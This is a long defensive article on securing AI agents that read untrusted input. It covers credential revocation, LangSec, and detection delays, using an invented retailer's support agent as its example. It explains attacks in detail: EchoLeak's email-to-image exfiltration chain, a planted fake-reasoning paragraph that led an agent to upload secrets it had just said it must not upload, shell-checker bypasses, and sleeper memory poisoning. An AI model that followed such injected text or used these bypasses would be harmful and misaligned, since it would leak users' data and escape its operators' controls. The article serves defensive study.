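# AI agents that read untrusted content: detecting a compromise and revoking access

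## What an AI agent can reach and what it means to compromise one

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and calls tools to read data or change things on someone's behalf. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move information between systems. An agent needs access to real accounts for this work, and it usually has to read emails, web pages or documents that strangers could have written. This combination makes agents hard to secure, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to steer it, and if they succeed, the agent acts with its owner's access.

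In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos advises operators to assume that the model will at some point follow an attacker's instructions, and to contain the damage with controls outside the model. To do this, an operator first needs to know what the agent can reach and how.

### The loop and the tools

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the standard agent loop, in which the agent receives a prompt from the user, then alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs until it requests no further tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) breaks a single turn into steps. The host, which is the ordinary software around the model, shows the model a list of tools. The model writes a structured call containing a tool's name and arguments. The host runs the call and returns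 the result to the model as new input.

The model never accesses an outside system directly. Every effect, meaning a change in the outside world that a tool call causes, depends on a program that could have blocked the call. Surapani and colleagues base their whole review on the point before the call runs, and treat the model's output as a request that another component must still authorise.

A model's context window is the text it works from at each step. It holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results so far. *Caging the Agents* (2026) points out that instructions and data are the same kind of token in that window. This is why a sentence in an email can work as a command. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and read in later ones.

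The calculations from here on use an invented agent. A retailer runs it on its support mailbox, where it reads 2,000 emails a day, searches customer records and sends replies. It cannot issue refunds itself, so it passes them to a second agent. It runs around the clock and makes 10 tool calls a minute, which is 14,400 a day, or about seven per email. Typical calls fetch the message, look up the customer, look up the order and send the reply. The agent's access tokens (explained below) last 60 minutes, and it holds a refresh token for getting new ones.

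The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting a model to systems such as the mailbox and the customer database. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a host, clients and servers. The host runs the conversation and creates one client for each server. Each server offers a narrow set of functions, such as searching customer records, and receives only what the host passes to it, while the full conversation stays with the host. A client requests a list of its server's tools, with a name, description and input format for each, and sends a call when the model produces one.

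MCP has spread widely. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released the current version in July 2026. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories by February 2026.

Tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The protocol's page on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. That is sensible for a desktop assistant, but no one will read 14,400 requests a day from a support mailbox, so the limits on an agent like the retailer's have to come from its credentials and from software that checks calls automatically.

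### How an agent holds authority

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that contacts an outside service as a client application like any other. The agent therefore uses the same types of credentials as other software, and most of these types predate language models.

People usually give an agent access through an OAuth grant. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where a user allows one application to use an account held with another. The agent's client sends the user to an authorization server, where the user signs in and approves a set of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. The server then issues an access token, a credential that the client presents with each request. It usually lasts minutes or hours. The server often also issues a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to get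 new access tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to attach the access token to every request it sends to an MCP server over the web. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. Authorization is optional in MCP, though, and South notes that the protocol's first design had no authentication.

One server issues a token and a different one accepts it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, gives the example of a desktop assistant and a file store. The file store validates tokens, while the authorization server, possibly run by another company, issues them. An operator who cancels a token at the issuer therefore relies on the cancellation reaching every service that would accept it.

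For the support agent, the refresh token matters more than any one access token, because the client exchanges it for a new access token every hour with no person involved. Cancelling the current access token but not the refresh token would delay an attacker by only a few seconds.

Other credentials involve no user. A static API key is a long secret string that identifies an account to a service, and whoever holds it can use it. Surapani and colleagues say these keys are revoked manually and irregularly, and note that the service cannot tell the intended agent from an impostor. MCP servers that run as local processes beside the host take their credentials from the environment, the settings the operating system passes to a program. API keys are often stored there.

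A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a machine or program, which then receives short-lived credentials automatically. This removes the need for a long-lived secret, but the credentials identify only the running program, not the user or task behind a request. Hijacked software on that machine keeps receiving new credentials for as long as the role stays attached.

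None of these credentials specifies what the agent is supposed to be doing. A scope such as "email.send" permits sending email but, as Surapani and colleagues observe, does not specify the recipients, the content or the task. The same permission therefore covers replying to a customer and sending a stranger a copy of the customer database.

There is usually a second layer of credentials behind the first. MCP's rules cover the link between client and server, but the server must also log in to the system that holds the data, and South reports that this step often relies on custom arrangements. In the retailer's case, the customer-records server might hold its own API key to the database, and that key would still work after the agent's token was cancelled.

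A gateway is a component between the agent and its tools that allows or denies each call. South describes the established pattern, in which one component intercepts the request and a separate service applies a written policy to decide whether to allow it. A gateway can also exchange the agent's token for the older key that a downstream service expects. The July 2026 version of MCP makes calls easier to check because each web request now includes the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without unpacking the message.

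An agent's reach widens further through delegation, when it passes some of its authority to another agent, process or service, as the support agent does when it hands over a refund. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should narrow at each step, so that an agent asked to summarise a document does not inherit the right to edit it. South adds that the receiving service should be able to tell the agent apart from the person it acts for. Many agents today impersonate their users, so the logs record an agent's refunds as if the customer-service manager had issued them.

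*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies that NSA (2026) announced in April, gives a hypothetical scenario close to the invented one. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component to which the organisation gave broad access at start-up. The agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request, and the attacker moves to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario shows why a list of what an agent can reach should include the agents that act on its requests.

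### A hijacked agent and a stolen credential

"Compromise" covers two situations that call for different responses.

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions while using its own valid credentials, so in McKerchar's words it "doesn't need a secret to abuse an API". The common route is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content the agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposed defence, assumes that the user's request is harmless and that the attacker cannot alter the model, the operator's instructions or the tools, and can only write text that the agent later retrieves. For the retailer, the attacker could be anyone who can email the support address. One message might tell the agent to look up other customers' addresses and include them in its reply. The agent's requests would then come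 from the right machine, with the right token, and stay within the approved scopes.

A stolen credential is a key or token taken from an agent that an attacker can use without the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them badly. The attacker needs no language model or clever wording, and the agent's instructions offer no protection because the agent isn't involved. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for tracing an agent's actions back to a human approval, lists injecting content and replaying captured tokens as separate attacker capabilities.

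Stopping the agent's process ends a hijack, at least until someone restarts it, because the attacker can act only through the agent. If the attacker has stolen a token, they can keep using it from their own computer after the agent is shut down. An operator who sees that the process is gone may conclude that the incident is over while the attacker is still reading customer records.

Binding a token to a cryptographic key, by contrast, protects against token theft but not against a hijacked agent. The client must prove with each request that it holds a private key, which is never sent with the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A hijacked agent has the key, however, and supplies a correct proof for the attacker's requests just as it does for the user's. Surapani and colleagues note that these tokens reduce replay but do not prove that the model selected a tool for an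 authorised purpose.

One kind of compromise can also turn into the other. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes an experiment in which an agent, with a command shell as its only tool, read Wikipedia pages containing a planted command. The command told it to search the workspace for ".env" files, where developers commonly keep keys and passwords, and upload the contents to a remote server. The user's prompt had warned the agent about malicious injections. In the run that the paper walks through, the agent first noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets. A planted paragraph, written to look like the agent's own reasoning, then overrode that judgement, and the agent uploaded the secrets.

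That attack uses a hijacked agent to steal credentials, so an operator who discovers a hijack should assume that any credential the agent could read has also been stolen. McKerchar's remedy is to keep credentials in a separate process that makes calls on the agent's behalf. A hijacked agent can still misuse its tools, but it has no credentials to leak.

### The timeline of a compromise

A compromise and the response to it run through a fixed order of events. The times below are invented, like the agent.

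| Event | Time | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the malicious email | Monday 09:00 | |
| Agent makes the first harmful call | Wednesday 14:00 | |
| Operator recognises the compromise | Wednesday 16:30 | Detection lag: 55 h 30 min |
| Operator orders revocation | Wednesday 16:50 | Decision lag: 20 min |
| Last service refuses the agent's requests | Wednesday 17:50 | Revocation lag: 60 min |

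The detection lag is the time from the start of a compromise until the operator recognises it. It includes any dormant period, here the 53 hours between the email and the first harmful call. An injected instruction can lie dormant if the agent saves it to persistent memory. McKerchar distinguishes injections that exist only in the current context window, and are lost when the session ends, from those that reach memory and load again in every later session. An attacker can also store a stolen credential and use it later. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that this is possible with leaked tokens in A2A, a protocol through which agents talk to one another, because A2A sets no strict expiry times for them. In a theft, the lag starts when the credential leaves the agent. The operator generally learns the starting time only afterwards, from logs, if at all.

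The decision lag is the time between recognizing a compromise and a person or automatic rule ordering that access be revoked. Twenty minutes is enough for staff to talk by phone and debate whether to take the support mailbox offline on a weekday afternoon.

The revocation lag runs from that order until the last service refuses the agent's requests. Here the operator cancels the refresh token at 16:50, but the agent had obtained a new access token moments earlier. The customer-records service checks tokens without contacting the issuer, so it accepts that access token until the token expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the trade-off: if the receiver can validate a token entirely offline, revoking it is extremely hard or even impossible. A service can check with the issuer on each request, which slows every transaction,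 or the issuer can keep tokens short-lived, perhaps five minutes, so that a revocation takes effect at the next renewal.

A faster agent can do more harm in each minute of this lag. For tokens that stay valid until they expire, *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) bounds the number of unauthorised operations after revocation begins by the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. In the example, the harmful calls could run for 230 minutes, from 14:00 to 17:50, and the operator already knew about the compromise for the last 80.

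The word "last" in the definition matters because a token may already have been used to create another token, start a long-running job, or approve an operation that no longer checks it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) concludes that revoking the first credential closes one path but may leave others open. If the mailbox rejects the support agent's requests at 16:51 but the customer database still accepts them at 17:40, the revocation lag has not ended. A refund that the second agent accepted at 16:45 may also go through even if the support agent's token is revoked.

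## Listing the untrusted inputs and treating the agent as a parser

The retailer's compromise started at 09:00 on Monday, when the agent read an email. To find where the next one could start, an operator needs to list everything the agent reads, who can write each item, and which tools the agent can still call after reading it. The list includes obvious entries, such as the body of an incoming email, and some that are easier to miss, such as the delivery note on a customer's record, which the customer typed into a web form and the agent reads on every lookup.

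An older theory in computer security treats hostile input as a program and the component that reads it as the machine that runs that program. The theory helps identify which entries on such a list are dangerous.

### What a parser does

A parser takes raw text or bytes, checks whether they are valid input, and turns them into a structure the rest of the program can use. For example, a date parser turns "7/10/2026" into a day, a month and a year, and rejects "banana". The rules for what counts as valid are called a grammar, and the set of strings the grammar allows is called a formal language.

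Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is the claim that many security holes start with the choice of input language. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) bases this claim on the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the power of the machine needed to recognise them. If the retailer's order numbers are two letters and eight digits, they form a regular language, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check them. Nested brackets, as in the JSON data format, need a machine with a stack. A message containing a length field, where one value determines how to read the rest, needs a still more powerful machine. At the top of the hierarchy, a recogniser may run forever on an invalid input, so no one can write a checker that always gives an answer.

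A designer who picks a language from the top of the hierarchy has therefore given the programmers an impossible task, usually without knowing it. They write a checker that works on most inputs, attackers look for inputs it gets wrong, and the programmers have to keep patching it. *The Science of Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2011) attributes a "huge share of insecurity" to message formats of this kind. LangSec researchers call a parser a "weird machine" when it is so complicated that an attacker can program it through its input. The remedy is to keep the input language simple and to reject anything outside it before any other code processes it.

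Trouble also arises when two components parse the same input differently, which is called a parser differential. For example, a British program reads "7/10/2026" as 7 October and an American one reads it as July 10. If one of them approves a request and the other carries it out, the action performed is not the one that was approved. Sassaman and colleagues point out that no general procedure can determine whether two grammars accept the same strings if the grammars are more complex than deterministic context-free, a class that covers most database query languages. Testing can find disagreements between parsers for such grammars, but it cannot show that none remain.

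### How far the theory carries over to agents

In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono apply this to language models' structured outputs, such as JSON records with fixed fields, and to their tool calls. In both cases, ordinary software has to parse text that a model wrote. A company that routes model traffic told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls. Developers tend to build the parsers for this text feature by feature and run them beside the main application with no isolation. An attacker who can influence the model's input can try to make the model produce text that breaks the parser, or a tool call that does damage by itself.

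One of their examples applies directly to the retailer. If the customer-search tool runs whatever database query the model writes, anyone who can steer the model can run any query the database account allows. If the tool instead accepts only an email address and builds the query itself, the attacker can choose only the address.

This argument is strong because it concerns the model's output, for which a programmer can write a formal grammar that defines exactly what a valid tool call looks like. The model's input has no such grammar, and the usual comparison with SQL injection shows why.

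Programs query databases in SQL. In an SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a query, and characters the visitor included end the text and begin a new command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which the program sends with a blank in it. The program supplies the value for the blank only after the database has parsed the query's structure, so the value cannot change that structure, whatever characters it contains.

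A model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database engine treats instructions and data differently by design, but inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, adds the distinction to a system that doesn't have it built in. He concludes that there is a good chance no one will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he warns that developers who assume the two are alike will pick the wrong defences.

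He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can't repair a model the way they can repair an ordinary confused deputy, so he gives much the same advice as McKerchar, which is to contain the damage.

Unlike a SQL database, which never needs to act on the contents of a surname field, the support agent also needs to act on what its emails say. A customer who writes "please check my other order too" expects a second lookup. Even perfect labels separating the operator's text from the customer's wouldn't determine which of the customer's requests to grant. Grammar can't determine this either, because an honest request and an attack can be the same kind of sentence.

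Nobody has proved that prompt injection is impossible to fix. The undecidability results concern formal grammars and do not by themselves establish anything about a model trained to ignore planted instructions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to computers that store code and data in the same memory, and David C notes that some processors now tag memory by purpose, which enforces a separation the original design lacked. According to Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, no one knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel can be immune. An operator deciding now what to connect to a mailbox should plan as if such a model can't be immune.

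### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail, files and chats to answer questions. It is a good test of the LangSec theory because some steps of the attack fit it exactly and one does not. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step to the defence it defeated.

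The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email to an employee. Microsoft ran a classifier meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model, but it let the email through because the attacker had phrased the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. At this point the email was only data in a mailbox.

Later the employee asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves text that seems relevant and places it in the model's context window. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email divided into sections on common office topics, each repeating the instructions. **Data first becomes instruction** when the email and the company's internal files are in the same context, and the model follows the outsider's instructions to pick out the most sensitive material there and place it inside a web address.

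The answer then goes through a filter that removes external links. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised only the common form, but the chat window also accepted a rarer one, in which the address is separate from the link text. The filter therefore let a link in the rarer form through as plain text, and the chat window displayed it as a working link. This mismatch between two programs reading the same string is called a parser differential.

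A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, so the researchers had the model output an image instead. Browsers fetch images automatically, and the request for the image carried the stolen data in its address.

The one remaining barrier was that Microsoft's page allowed the browser to load images only from an approved list of domains. A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address supplied to it as a parameter, so the attacker supplied the address of their own server. The browser sent the request because the Teams domain was approved, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server. The attacker also had the model leave the email out of its cited sources, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

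Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that a working product allowed this attack, but not how often attackers use it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of the same type, a Copilot vulnerability from February 2024 in which an injected email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click.

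Three of the four crossings have conventional repairs. Microsoft could make the filter and the display parse Markdown the same way, stop loading remote images, or take the Teams service off the allowlist. These are bugs between parsers, which LangSec describes well. The crossing inside the model has no such repair. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping external text in tags and telling the model never to obey instructions inside them, and they think a hard separation could have blocked the attack. But tags only make the attack less likely to succeed, for the reason David C gives.

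Willison (2025) generalizes the case into a test for any agent. A system is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The retailer's agent has all three, and an attacker would not need a trick with image addresses to get data out, because the agent sends email as part of its job.

### The second parser, behind the model

A check on a model's output is reliable only to the extent that it interprets the output the same way as the program that receives it next. Li (2026) measured this in *ParseGap* for coding agents, which propose commands for a shell, the program that runs typed instructions on a computer. A checker reads each command, compares it with a policy, and either approves it or asks the developer. The agent then passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again independently.

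Li fed commands to the unmodified checkers of eight widely used coding agents. He ran the same commands in Bash, a standard shell, inside an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. He counted a violation when a checker allowed a command whose real effects broke the policy. He traced the violations to 17 separate causes.

Some of the flaws were pure parser differentials, in which the checker and the shell parse the same input differently. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI rely on the same open-source parser, which in one situation folds a second command into the text of the first. The checker then treats the input as one harmless command, but the shell runs two. Li is withholding the exact triggers while vendors prepare fixes.

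A larger group involved no parsing error. Many utilities for inspecting files can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments, and a checker that approves the utility by name also allows those uses. Li tested eight checkers on 55 such cases. The best allowed 9, Mistral Vibe allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe had hand-written guards for 15 individual programs.

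OpenAI's Codex CLI had a third kind of fault. Its read-only sandbox, which confines commands at the operating-system level, prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases. But Codex skipped the sandbox when a command matched the user's list of allowed programs, and 39 of the 55 then succeeded. Developers who added these rules to make the agent safer therefore turned off the stronger protection for matching commands.

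Li then had two current models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, drive the real products. Forbidden effects occurred with every pairing of agent and model. Where the user had configured restrictions, the OpenAI model produced forbidden effects in 32 of 33 trials and the DeepSeek model in 24 of 33. The prompts mostly asked for the commands directly, so these figures show that the gates fail when tested, but not how often a planted instruction would get a model to issue those commands.

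Li's own repair, ShellPlan, follows LangSec closely. It accepts a strict subset of the shell language, parses each command once, checks the arguments against a list of permitted forms, and runs the parsed version directly, so the command is never parsed again. In a benchmark with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with no gate, in 6 of 90 with a second language model as judge, and in none with ShellPlan. Agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, against 93 with no gate. Most of the drop came from smaller models that could not rephrase a refused command. ShellPlan also refused every read-only step in one set of recorded agent sessions because each command began by changing directory. Li ran these tests himself, though he froze the code and registered the outside evaluation in advance.

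The support agent has no shell, but other systems act as second parsers of its output. The customer-search tool turns an argument into a query, the recipient's mail program renders links and images in a reply, and the refund agent issues a payment based on a note.

### Filters and trained resistance

Many operators start with a filter that scans incoming text for injections, or with a model trained to resist them. Developers usually test these defences on known attacks, but real attackers learn how the defence works and keep rewriting their injections until one passes.

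*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). One of the twelve was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. David C cites Microsoft's finding that such marking makes injection harder. The two results are compatible, since a defence can stop most existing attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

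Trained resistance varies a lot between models. In a smaller set of Li's trials, the instructions came from a planted project file, as they would in a real injection, and two of the coding agents read it. The OpenAI model carried out the instructions in all 9 trials, and the DeepSeek model did so in 3 of the 9. Choosing the DeepSeek model would help, but 3 failures in 9 trials are too many to justify giving an agent access to a customer database.

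Even a very good filter is likely to miss an injected email if an attacker sends enough of them. Suppose the retailer's filter stops 99% of injected emails and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 variations has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, and one who sends 300 has about a 95% chance. A hundred emails is one-twentieth of the mailbox's daily traffic, and an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, around 20 customers a day get no answer.

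Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks and because failed attempts leave traces. David C advises buyers to avoid any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He puts more weight on limits that don't involve a model.

### Designs that shrink the surface, and what they cost

David C's simplest rule, which comes from a public exchange between Willison and another developer, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the retailer isn't allowed to search the customer database, so a model that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

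Dongol proves a version of this rule for agents that plan first and execute afterwards. A trusted planner fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor allows or denies each call. Dongol calls an agent secure if it leaks nothing beyond what a hypothetical agent would leak by running the same plan and never obeying untrusted text. His computer-checked proof shows that this holds if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets do not affect when the model obeys an injection.

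It is safer for the agent to give up its sending tool before it reads the email. If it reads the email and then the secret while it still has the tool, an injected call can send the secret out. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret isn't enough either, because the agent may already hold sensitive data in memory from an earlier session.

However, an agent that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't reply to that email. Dongol notes that a monitor denying every call would count as perfectly secure by his definition, so operators have to measure usefulness separately. His results also don't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as the support agent currently does, or hijacks that do damage without leaking anything, such as by issuing an unwarranted refund.

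Human approval can keep a tool available if the person approves the specific action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the next use of the send tool, and an injected call uses that approval to send a message containing private data. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this. At 30 seconds each, approving the retailer's 2,000 daily replies would take nearly 17 hours of staff time.

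Another design separates reading from planning. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A second model, or ordinary code, plans the tool calls and sees only the quarantined model's answers, never the text itself. An injection can then only falsify an answer. The harm a false answer can do depends on its type. A choice among eight request categories can carry three bits of information, while a free-text summary can carry an entire customer record or new instructions. The quarantined model must also receive no secrets, since anything it receives can influence its answer.

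David C names two papers from 2025 as early major work on designs like these. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed CaMeL, which keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls. The system can then check tags attached to the data before allowing a value into a particular call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, followed with a set of architectures for different kinds of task. All of these designs lose flexibility, because no one can fix an agent's plan in advance if it must decide its next step from what it has just read.

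Zhang and colleagues add a short-lived agent for each task. The agent receives only the data that task needs, and the system discards the agent afterwards. Their AgentSandbox is more a conceptual framework than a product, but the retailer could apply the idea with little effort by starting a fresh session for each email. This would clear any injection that had not reached persistent memory.

The operator controls both ends of an exchange between two agents, so it can choose the language they use. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) proposes one for this purpose. Every message must belong to the deterministic context-free class, where each valid message has exactly one reading. Agents can teach one another new message types, but a new type cannot refer to itself, exceed fixed limits on size and depth, or redefine the eight basic types. O'Connor proved these properties with a proof-checking program and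 extracted a working parser from the proofs.

The guarantee covers only the parser. CBCL messages may contain quoted text, and if the receiving agent's model reads that text, an injection inside it still works. This is a reason to drop the free text from the retailer's refund requests. An order number, an amount and a reason code are enough for the refund agent, and a simple program can check all three.

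### An inventory for the support agent

The most reliable way to build the list is to write down every field that each tool returns, along with anything the host adds to the context. The operator then asks who could have typed the contents of each field. The support agent's four relevant tools are customer search, order lookup, sending replies and requesting refunds.

| Input | Who can write to it | Tools reachable after the agent reads it | What to change |
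|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Anyone who knows the address | All four | A quarantined model with no tools returns a request category and an order number |
| Sender's address and display name | Anyone; senders can forge both | All four | The mail system verifies the address and passes it to customer search; drop the display name |
| Attachments | Anyone | All four | Do not open them automatically; pass them to staff |
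| Quoted earlier messages | The sender, who can alter the quotation | All four | Fetch the thread from the retailer's own archive, and treat it like a new email |
| Names and delivery notes on customer records | Customers, through web forms; staff | All four, with personal data already in context | Return only the fields the reply needs; leave out notes |
| Order and courier status | The courier company; marketplace sellers | All four, with personal data already in context | Convert to a fixed list of status codes |
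| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs each MCP server | All four, in every session, before any email arrives | Keep a reviewed copy and block changes until someone approves them |
| Replies from the refund agent | The refund agent, which may repeat a customer's words | All four, including another refund request | Accept only "approved", "refused" or "needs a person" |
| Persistent memory | The agent, after reading any of the above | All four, in later sessions | Turn it off, or store only checked values |

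The third column hardly varies, which is the main finding of the exercise. A single model reads every input in the same context, with every tool available, so a courier's status message could influence the agent's actions as much as the retailer's own instructions. At 10 calls a minute, a hijacked agent that alternates between looking up a customer and emailing the result could send out 300 people's records in an hour.

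With the changes in place, most emails follow a fixed path. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a category, such as "late delivery", and an order number. Ordinary code checks the number's format, then looks up the order only if it belongs to the verified sender. The code inserts the order's status into a template reply, which goes to the address on file. An attacker can still lie about the category or ask about their own order, which any customer may do. They can't reach anyone else's record through the email, because its text doesn't determine whose record the code opens.

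The drawback is that the retailer's staff must handle the emails that fit no category. If those make up 15% of the total, staff receive 300 a day, which at three minutes each is 15 hours of work a day. Some staff will ask for an assistant to summarise the difficult ones. That assistant would read the messages that the fixed path had rejected, so it needs its own row in the table and should have no tools.

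## Why a compromise goes unnoticed, and for how long

The retailer took 55 and a half hours to recognise that an attacker had hijacked its support agent. For the first 53 hours the agent did nothing harmful, and the only evidence was one strange email among about 4,400. In the remaining two and a half hours the agent made 1,500 tool calls, some of them harmful, and nobody noticed the harmful ones straight away.

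### Why harmful calls look normal

A hijacked agent uses its own valid token within its approved scopes, so the services it calls accept its requests. A gateway that allows only listed tools accepts them too, because the list has to include the tools the agent normally needs, such as customer search and email for a support agent. Security teams often watch for failed logins and refused requests, but a hijack produces neither unless the attacker asks for something outside the agent's permissions.

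Each harmful call also resembles a legitimate one. The support agent looks up about 2,000 customers a day. Suppose an attacker makes it look up 20 more each day and email each record to an outside address. That adds 40 calls to a daily total of 14,400, or less than 0.3%, and leaks 7,300 records over a year. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls such attacks emergent because the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any single one. To detect the attack, someone would have to notice that the agent looked up a customer unrelated to the email it was answering and then sent a message to a third person. If the customer database and the mail server keep separate logs, neither log contains the whole sequence.

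A compromised agent may still give good answers. A customer who writes during the attack gets a correct reply about a late parcel and has no reason to complain. A victim of EchoLeak might have noticed the broken image, but at the retailer no employee reads the replies as they go out, and the customers whose records leak never see the conversation in which this happens.

Failed attacks can go unnoticed too. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models against planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often refused openly, while the others more often ignored the text without comment. Ignoring an attack is a good outcome for that one email, but the operator doesn't learn that someone is trying to compromise the agent.

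### How long the harm can take to follow

Chu surveys 116 papers published up to April 2026 and sorts attacks into four classes by the time between planting an attack and the harm it causes. The last class has two forms.

| Class | When the harm follows | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | Within the same model call | An email makes the agent add another customer's address to the reply it is writing |
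| Session-persistent | Later in the same session | An instruction in one email affects the replies to the next ten |
| Cross-session | In a later session, through persistent memory | The agent saves a false note on Monday and acts on it on Wednesday |
| Not bounded by sessions: drift | Gradually, with no planted instruction | After months of pushy emails, the agent requests refunds more and more readily |
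| Not bounded by sessions: dormant | When a trigger appears, which may be never | Someone tampered with the model's training, and a certain phrase changes its behaviour |

Most existing defences address instantaneous attacks, which an operator can catch as they happen. The retailer's compromise was cross-session. Chu explains that such attacks are hard to see because saving a false note looks like an ordinary memory write, using it looks like an ordinary memory read, and no single session contains both. An investigator who pulls the log for Wednesday at 14:00 finds an agent acting on its own notes, but the email that explains those notes is in Monday's log.

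Dormant triggers can evade testing as well as monitoring. If a trigger phrase appears in one email out of 100,000, a test with 10,000 ordinary emails has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a live agent that reads 2,000 emails a day would encounter it every 50 days on average. If the attacker chooses a phrase that never occurs by accident, no amount of ordinary test email will reveal it. Chu limits this category to tampering with a model's weights or training data, which someone who only emails the retailer can't do. But a false memory with a narrow enough condition would behave the same way in a test.

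The classes measure only how long the harm takes to begin, not how long the attacker stays. They leave out stolen credentials, which can also sit unused for weeks. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check the classification. This affects the exact counts more than the survey's finding that none of the benchmarks it covers tests attacks whose harm appears in a later session.

### Memory poisoning, measured stage by stage

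Pulipaka and colleagues have since measured such an attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, from start to finish. The attacker controls one document that the user shares with an assistant, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The attacker can't see the assistant's instructions or stored memories and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker wants the assistant to remember something false about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

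A false memory does harm only if the assistant stores it, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. The researchers measured these three stages separately so that they would have enough cases to study the last two even in a model that rarely stores false memories.

The researchers wrote the attack text with two language models. One proposed a template, the other explained its failures, and the first revised it. The revised template worked with many documents and many false memories, so an attacker would not have to start again for each victim. Many memory systems retrieve whatever most resembles the current request, so the researchers could also reword a false memory to resemble requests the user was likely to make.

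The storage test used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned how the assistant talks, such as a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it concerned what the assistant does with its tools. For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of these false memories, mixed each with harmless ones, and started a new session without the original document. They tested the memories about talk in conversations of three to six turns, and the memories about actions in a simulated workspace built on OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. A language model judged the results.

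The table gives the rates for false memories about actions when the later request was related. It has two storage rates because some assistants select what to remember and others leave this to a separate program. The last column is the first storage rate multiplied by the retrieval and action rates.

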